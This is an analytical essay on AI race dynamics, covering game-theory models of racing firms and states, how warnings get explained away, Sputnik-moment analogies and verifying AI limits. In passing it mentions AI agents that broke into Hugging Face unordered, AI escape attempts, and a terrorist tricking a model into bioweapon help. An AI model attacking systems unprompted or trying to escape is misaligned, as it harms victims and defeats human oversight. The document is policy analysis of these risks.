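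Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model such a race between two firms. Each can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances steadily. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Both firms share the danger, as in Tan's model, but here it has the opposite effect. When the danger is low, the firms end up racing. In a middle range, they may either race or keep pace with safety research. When the danger is high, only keeping pace with safety research is stable.

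The danger deters these firms because a pause by the leader gives safety research time to catch up, and its rival can see the pause and respond. Slowing down together becomes more profitable than racing together once the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. If racing adds 5 percentage points a year to profit growth, for example, the risk must exceed 5 per cent a year. In the middle range, the risk is above this threshold but too low to prevent one firm from cheating. After a warning, both firms may then prefer a slower pace but still race because neither believes the other will slow down.

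In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. They can act on this preference only if they can observe each other. When they cannot do so properly, they fall into a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will give up first. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder the longer firms can hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

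Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information. In their two-team example with full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if both teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader who knows a rival is close reduces safety to stay ahead. But these teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't respond to each other. The continuing race between AI companies is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, so detailed incident reports probably help on balance. Tan warns that late in the race, a state that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

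### States, firms and a common rule

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that might build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in almost every field. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing none. The outcome depends on how bad the catastrophe seems, how much the winner gains, how far ahead one state is and how uncertain the technology is. They describe four possible "worlds":

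- Preemption: both states race because they fear the rival's victory more than the catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Trust: both prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will race.
- Subversion: the front-runner pauses, but the state behind sees a chance to overtake it.
- Safe harmony: both pause because the catastrophe looks too costly to risk.

A sufficiently alarming warning could stop two states from trying to preempt each other, though it would not necessarily bring them into harmony. If the United States has the large lead that President Trump claims, a warning might lead Washington to slow down and tempt Beijing to catch up.

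Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters and polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. These show what the public and some experts think, but the model is about what governments believe. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The assumption that a pause removes all risk also favours their conclusion.

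Leaders could believe a warning and still race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Their estimate of the prize therefore matters as much as their estimate of the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for a somewhat lower estimate of the prize, partly because cyberattacks could take away much of the front-runner's advantage. If second place in the illustration were worth 5 instead of nothing, the safer state's advantage from racing at a D of 100 would fall from 14 to 9.75.

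In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) estimates how much a common rule would add to companies' voluntary restraint. He models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule that set one pace for all three in their joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4.1 per cent. If only one lab adopted the slower pace, its rivals would also slow down, but not as much.

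Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the competition so that the labs race at the assumed speed. These figures are therefore not forecasts, and his comparison between remedies is more useful. Even if every lab spent 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the racing risk would fall only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Gan also expects the White House accord not to slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by speeding up. In his model, a warning that only led to better safety checks would help, but much less than a limit on speed that applied to everyone.

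### How people might explain a warning away

All these models assume that the racers understand what a warning means. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, doubt that they would. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a terrorist who uses AI to create a devastating biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must rush to build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick.

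If a terrorist used a chatbot to help design a virus, the public could easily overlook the chatbot's role and might see AI mainly as part of the rescue. Proving that the chatbot had helped would be even harder than settling where COVID-19 came from. The terrorist could have spread the questions over several accounts and models, and a company that found the conversations would have a reason to keep quiet. Meanwhile, scientists would probably be using AI to develop tests and vaccines. Anthropic made a milder version of the argument that AI is part of the solution in 2025, when it responded to hackers' misuse of Claude by calling for more AI in cyber defence.

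As with the anthrax letters of 2001, part of the remedy would suit the problem. Faster vaccines could save many people after an attack, but they would not stop a chatbot from helping the next attacker. Better controls on who can use the most capable biological tools would address that more directly. A need for vaccines also does not show that companies must race to build more powerful general models, since a specialised system might be able to help develop them.

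A warning that does little damage is also easy to dismiss because what some people see as a narrow escape, others see as proof that the safeguards worked or that the danger was exaggerated. The 32 accidents on the Pentagon's list, none of which caused a nuclear explosion, can be read either way. People also get used to small failures. Yudkowsky and Soares expect each escape attempt by an AI to seem like old news because an earlier, clumsier one did no harm. They add that the damage need not grow in proportion to the danger, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

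They also doubt that AI companies know enough to learn from their accidents. After a fire killed the crew of the Apollo 1 spacecraft in 1967, NASA's engineers identified probable causes, including damaged wiring and a cabin full of pure oxygen, and changed the design. AI developers train their systems without fully understanding how they work, so they may suppress a fault without finding its cause. This is a serious difference, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack still learned a good deal from the agents' written reasoning and found faults that OpenAI could correct, though they could not explain the models' behaviour as engineers explain a short circuit.

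In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to earlier signs of trouble as "a collective shrug". That now looks too bleak, because in 2026 companies delayed training and governments at least talked about incidents. The broader argument is hard to test, because its supporters can count both a weak response and a misguided one in its favour. Strict limits that lasted for years after an AI incident would be good evidence against it.

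### Preparing before the warning

They conclude that governments should act on the evidence they already have, and that campaigners should prepare now for any clearer warning. They cite COVID-19 as a missed opportunity. Even the possibility that the virus had leaked from a laboratory might have persuaded governments to ban experiments that make viruses deadlier or more contagious, but most of this research continued. They acknowledge that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop publicly funding it.

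As an example of successful preparation, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American officials who used the September 11 attacks to pursue a war in Iraq that they already wanted. They suggest that politicians might similarly use a minor disaster caused by a fairly simple AI to ban superintelligence. This would be close to what Gibbs calls a pretext of convenience. The ban might still be justified, but its supporters would need evidence about superintelligence as well as about the accident.

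Tan also thinks a warning can help only if it leads to changes in what the racers stand to gain or lose. He proposes two changes. A developer would deposit money before deploying AGI and lose it if the system had no independent safety certificate, and the winner would have to share the prize. In his model, with a deployment cost of 5 and a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 100, the loser would need 40 per cent of the prize to remove the incentive to deploy too early. Washington and Beijing seem very unlikely to agree to share the prize, and no regulator stands above both of them to hold the deposits. Either idea could work more easily between companies in one country.

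The case for preparing a proposal in advance is still persuasive, because a ready-made solution is one of the five proposed conditions for an international agreement. But preparation works equally well for those who want a faster race, and the Pentagon already had its plans in 2026. Campaigners for a pause will therefore also need officials willing to sponsor their proposal and some way to verify that a rival has stopped. Without that verification, the joint halt in the illustration is not possible.

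### What an experiment could test

Published survey experiments do not appear to have tested these predictions directly. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest. It asked people to compare pairs of proposed AI regulations, choose one from each pair, and rate their support for both. The proposals varied randomly in whether their purpose was to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This design can show whether people value safety more than innovation, but not whether an accident changes their minds, because the study did not vary whether one had occurred.

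A more direct test would have some respondents read about an AI accident in an American laboratory, others about the same accident in a Chinese one, and a third group about no accident. Respondents would then choose between a faster national programme, a pause by their own country alone and a joint halt with inspections. If Tan's saviour premium matters, Americans who read about the Chinese accident should favour the faster programme more than those who read about the American one. If the location makes no difference, the premium is probably a poor guide to public opinion.

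Officials might answer differently from the public because they would be responsible for the result. A war game could put them under time pressure, let a rival team respond to their choices, and test whether they would accept a joint halt with imperfect inspections. However, players who know that nobody will die may take risks they would avoid in office.

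## Where the historical analogies fail

Politicians and investors usually argue from history rather than from models like these. In debates about AI, their favourite comparison is the "Sputnik moment", an event that reveals a rival's lead and should shock a country into catching up. Since 2016 people have applied the phrase to a board game, a missile test and a chatbot. All three were surprising displays of capability, not safety incidents.

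### Three Sputnik moments

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese world champion. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who had advised the government on the plan called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their strategy at once.

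The phrase suited people who wanted China to invest in AI. The professors had helped to shape the plan (The Verge, *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI*, 2017). Kai-Fu Lee, who used the comparison (Newsweek, 2019), is a venture capitalist who backs Chinese AI companies. In a book extract published by the Asia Society, he notes that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke's defeat.

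Few governments could write such a plan in two months, and Ding shows that much of it was older. The "Internet Plus" initiative, which the government later tied to AI, dates from 2015. Three agencies published a robotics plan in April 2016, a month after Lee Sedol lost, so they had presumably drafted most of it already. In February 2017, before Ke played, officials added AI to a list of large state research projects. Lee Sedol's defeat may have helped get AI onto that list, but Creemers, Triolo and colleagues describe the 2017 plan in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* as "a legacy of central planning" rather than a moonshot.

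AlphaGo did reflect a real lead, but its win at Go didn't show how large that lead was. Ding combined figures on chips, data, research and commercial activity into an index on which the United States scored 33 and China 17. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* recounts that commentators then called China's plan a Sputnik moment for Washington. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) contrasted China's ambitions with the roughly $1 billion a year the American government had been spending on unclassified AI research.

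The second case was China's flight of a hypersonic glider around the world on 27 July 2021. Hypersonic weapons fly at five or more times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way to a target. After the Financial Times revealed the test in October, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it was "very close" to a Sputnik moment, a phrase he had seen in the newspapers (Janes, *China tests hypersonic weapon, US JCS chairman confirms*). China said it had tested a reusable space vehicle (Burns, 2021, *Gen. Milley calls Chinese weapon test 'very concerning'*). A week later Milley partly withdrew the comparison, saying that Sputnik had been new, whereas the United States had worked on hypersonic missiles for years (Bertuca, 2021, *Milley says China's 'very significant' hypersonic test creates 'strategic instability'*). He also wanted better communication with the Chinese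 military.

Milley's deputy, General John Hyten, had the more specific aim of letting the Pentagon test and fail more often. In CBS News' *No. 2 in U.S. military reveals new details about China's hypersonic weapons*, he said that China had carried out hundreds of hypersonic tests in five years, while the United States had carried out nine. He complained to reporters from Breaking Defense and other outlets that one failed American test can lead to hearings and a long delay.

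By Hyten's count, China was clearly ahead in testing, and it had already fielded one such weapon, but it is much less clear that this mattered. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *De-hyping China's Missile Test* describes the test as combining two old technologies, and the defence analyst William Hartung notes that the glider missed its target by 24 miles. The most substantial worry was the weapon's route. War on the Rocks' *China's Hypersonic Weapons Tests Don't Have to be a Sputnick Moment* explains that such a weapon could approach over the South Pole, while American warning systems mainly cover the north. But China could already hit the United States with nuclear missiles, so a new route added little to the danger.

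American spending did not jump and stay high after China's 2021 hypersonic test, as it had after Sputnik. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* puts the Pentagon's request for hypersonic research at $4.7 billion for fiscal year 2023, and its 2025 edition gives $6.9 billion for 2025 and $3.9 billion for 2026. Congress had also ordered faster work before the test, in a 2018 law. The Pentagon has since proposed a buildup. *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Navy wants 4,500 intermediate-range hypersonic missiles by fiscal 2031, for $10.1 billion. The test is a weak explanation for that proposal, which came more than four years later.

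### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in steps. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes R1 as matching OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and reportedly costing less than $6 million to train, on chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American export rules. A week later Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day, a record for any company.

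The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*). His firm, a16z, had invested heavily in companies developing open models, according to a news report reposted in Kowatek's *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley's AI landscape*, so it stood to gain if Washington treated open models as a national asset. Four days after Andreessen's remark became news, his colleague Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, credited the costly federal crash programme that followed Sputnik with decades of American dominance.

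DeepSeek's R1 caught up with a model that OpenAI had already released, which suggests that the American lead was short but does not show a Chinese one. The reported cost also left out DeepSeek's earlier research. Malik argued in the Observer that the Sputnik comparison revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek (*DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, 2025). A year later, Siegler called the episode a Sputnik moment "that sputtered" (*DeepSought*). By then Nvidia's value had passed $5 trillion (Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026*, 2026).

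In July 2026, *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026) still described a Chinese AI model as today's equivalent of Sputnik. A World Economic Forum article (2025) traces the groundwork for DeepSeek's success to years of Chinese policy that began with the 2017 plan. If AlphaGo did speed up that plan, then the Sputnik moment it gave China helped to produce the one DeepSeek gave the United States.

### When the machine is the actor

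The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident, so it resembles NORAD's false alarms or a laboratory leak more than it resembles Sputnik. But AI also differs from those cases in ways that make a buildup easier or harder to justify.

Private companies own the AI systems and hold the evidence about incidents. In 1964 only one government agency could check the translations that seemed to prove a North Vietnamese attack, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI held the records. This makes it harder for a government to blame a rival on its own authority, because the company may contradict it. That favours restraint, but the company can also describe its own failure first, so the benefit depends on whether outsiders can examine the records.

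An AI system may itself carry out an attack that nobody ordered, in which case advocates of a buildup have no enemy to point to. This too favours restraint, but only once investigators know the cause. Until then, officials who expect a foreign attack will probably interpret the incident as one.

An AI buildup may enlarge the hazard that caused the incident. Buying MX missiles did not make airliners more likely to stray over Soviet territory, but training more capable agents could make the next break-in worse. The closest precedent is American biodefence, in which every new laboratory added a chance of an accident. The added risk is in principle a strong argument against a buildup, but that argument did little to stop the spread of laboratories. Its strength also depends on what a country builds, since a data centre that runs existing models for hospitals adds much less risk than one that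 trains a stronger hacking agent.

The best argument for a buildup is that a model that can attack can also defend, as Anthropic stressed with Mythos Preview, whereas a missile cannot repair the damage another missile does. This mainly supports giving defenders the best existing model. To justify racing faster to build a stronger one, advocates would have to show that current models miss flaws that attackers will soon find.

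### Counting, paying and copying

Once American analysts had good photographs, they could count Soviet launchers, and the count ended the belief in a missile gap. As the defence analyst Paul Scharre points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), AI systems are much harder to count. People instead compare computing power, test scores, research papers or users, and which country leads can depend on the measure. In Ding's index, China trailed in everything except data. It would have drawn level only if data had been given more than four times the weight of each of the other three factors, and the figures don't show how much weight data should have.

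More recent figures can also be quoted selectively. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI innovation*, Chinese open models rose from 1.2 per cent of use to 30 per cent during 2025, based on data from OpenRouter, a platform that connects developers to many models. The same brief says that American companies still release the most capable models. Either finding can be quoted alone, whether to frighten Congress or to reassure it. Without a unit to count, threats are easier to inflate, and no photograph will end the dispute. Analysts can, however, download a model like R1 and test it, which nobody in Washington could do with a Soviet rocket in 1957, so the claims most open to exaggeration are those about models that companies have not released.

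The money also comes from different places. In 1950 Truman needed Congress to pay for rearmament, and the invasion of South Korea helped him get the votes. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of it was for AI, and the companies didn't need Congress to approve it. The Pentagon's $29.5 billion request for its AI Arsenal is about 4 per cent of that total. Federal spending on AI research has levelled off at around $3.3 billion a year, according to the Atlantic Council.

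AI companies already have the money to expand, so a buildup in AI can start and continue without any incident. This weakens the claim that an incident caused one. An incident's effects may also show up less in military budgets than in government decisions about permits, export limits and safety rules. After an accident, those decisions can help or hinder a buildup, but the companies can still expand if the government does nothing.

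Finally, rivals can copy AI more quickly than they could copy a missile such as the Minuteman. They can train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation, and anyone can run a model whose maker publishes it. A short lead weakens the claim that winning a race brings lasting safety. It also makes a pause riskier, because a rival needs less time to catch up. Which effect matters more depends on how much officials value a lead of a few months. If they think it could be decisive, they will race harder. If an accident involves a model that others have already copied, one company's pause will not remove the danger, which strengthens the case for both common rules and better defences.

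### What an outsider could verify

Comparisons with nuclear restraint are weaker because AI development is harder to detect and trace from abroad. Other countries could detect fallout from atmospheric tests and from Chernobyl, but training an AI model releases nothing that a foreign laboratory could pick up. The closest equivalent is a break-in by an AI system, which the victim may notice. But fallout contains substances that help scientists identify its source, while a break-in can be hard to trace. Hugging Face could tell that an AI system had attacked it, but for days could not tell whose system it was.

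Reactor inspectors also have an easier task than AI inspectors would. They measure uranium and plutonium, which take up space and which nobody can duplicate. A trained model is a file that can be copied, so an inspector could account for every chip in a data centre and still not know how many copies of the model were stored elsewhere.

Satellites can photograph large data centres, and their power supply gives a rough idea of how much computing they do. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments can try to trace sales. But none of this shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

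In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether a training run had broken an agreed limit. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Developers would keep records of every large training run, inspectors would check that the recorded training could have produced the snapshots, and governments would track chips so that nobody could hide a stock of them. But Washington and Beijing would both have to admit the inspectors and trust the software on the chips. The method would probably miss improvements that need little computing, and it could not show whether a company had tested its model carefully.

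Agreeing on inspections is an obstacle to limits on AI training, as it was to a ban on underground nuclear tests in 1963. A duty to report accidents, like the one governments accepted after Chernobyl, is a more promising model. It needs less inspection, since the victim of a break-in can often report it even if the company stays silent.

### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argues that "arms race" does not describe military AI because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He also applies Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which two comparable rivals raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time in response to each other. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10 per cent, and sometimes 20 or 25. In fiscal 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI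 research and development, about 0.7 per cent of its budget of more than $700 billion.

That figure is old, so the test is worth repeating. Had the Pentagon added the whole $29.5 billion to its 2020 budget in a single year, the budget would have grown by about 4 per cent, which is normal. AI spending alone would grow much faster, by about 29 per cent a year, if it went from $5 billion in 2020 to $29.5 billion in 2027, though the two figures cover different things and the second is only one part of a request. Wallace's definition concerns total military spending, so Scharre's conclusion probably still holds under that definition. The test also needs a Chinese figure, and China doesn't publish a suitable one.

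Scharre thinks military AI creates a security dilemma, in which one side automates more of its forces to react faster and the other follows, until commanders can no longer keep up with the fighting. Each side may also field systems before testing them properly, simply because it believes it is in a race.

Others consider the race real. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute in 2026, says that the United States and China are "actively racing" to build AI-powered weapons and that this contributes to record military spending. His examples include Chinese robot "wolves" that can fire weapons and an American start-up that wants to build 50,000 humanoid robots by 2027. These examples show that both countries are arming with AI, which Scharre accepts, but not how much of the total growth in military spending is due to AI.

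Other critics doubt the American account that China is racing to build AGI or superintelligence first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of this account. A longer passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that many of its promoters stand to gain from investment or looser rules, and that the real race is among American companies. *Against racing to AGI* also denies that a race to AGI is under way, and cites as an example OpenAI's warning that copyright rules would hurt America's chances against China.

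"Fiction" seems too strong a word for the wider competition. Ding found that Chinese officials used American AI strategy as a reference point as early as 2017. "Fiction" fits the race to AGI better, but a fictional race can become real if one side acts on it. *The three main doctrines* also cites journalists who found Biden's senior officials blunt in private about keeping China from winning, so some of the belief was sincere. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that compared the task in AI to the Manhattan Project, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). That order gives Chinese officials good reason to think the Americans are racing, whatever their own government had planned.

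### What the old cases still explain

The older cases remain useful where the outcome depended on people rather than on the technology. Scharre's example of haste is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so people skipped tests even without pressure from a foreign rival. An AI company with a release date faces the same kind of pressure.

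The missile gap is still the best guide to a surprising AI release. Hartung thinks it is a closer match than Sputnik for the 2021 hypersonic test, and it is also a closer match for DeepSeek's R1. The test and the release each proved that something worked. Others added forecasts of how many more would follow and how soon, often with a budget in mind.
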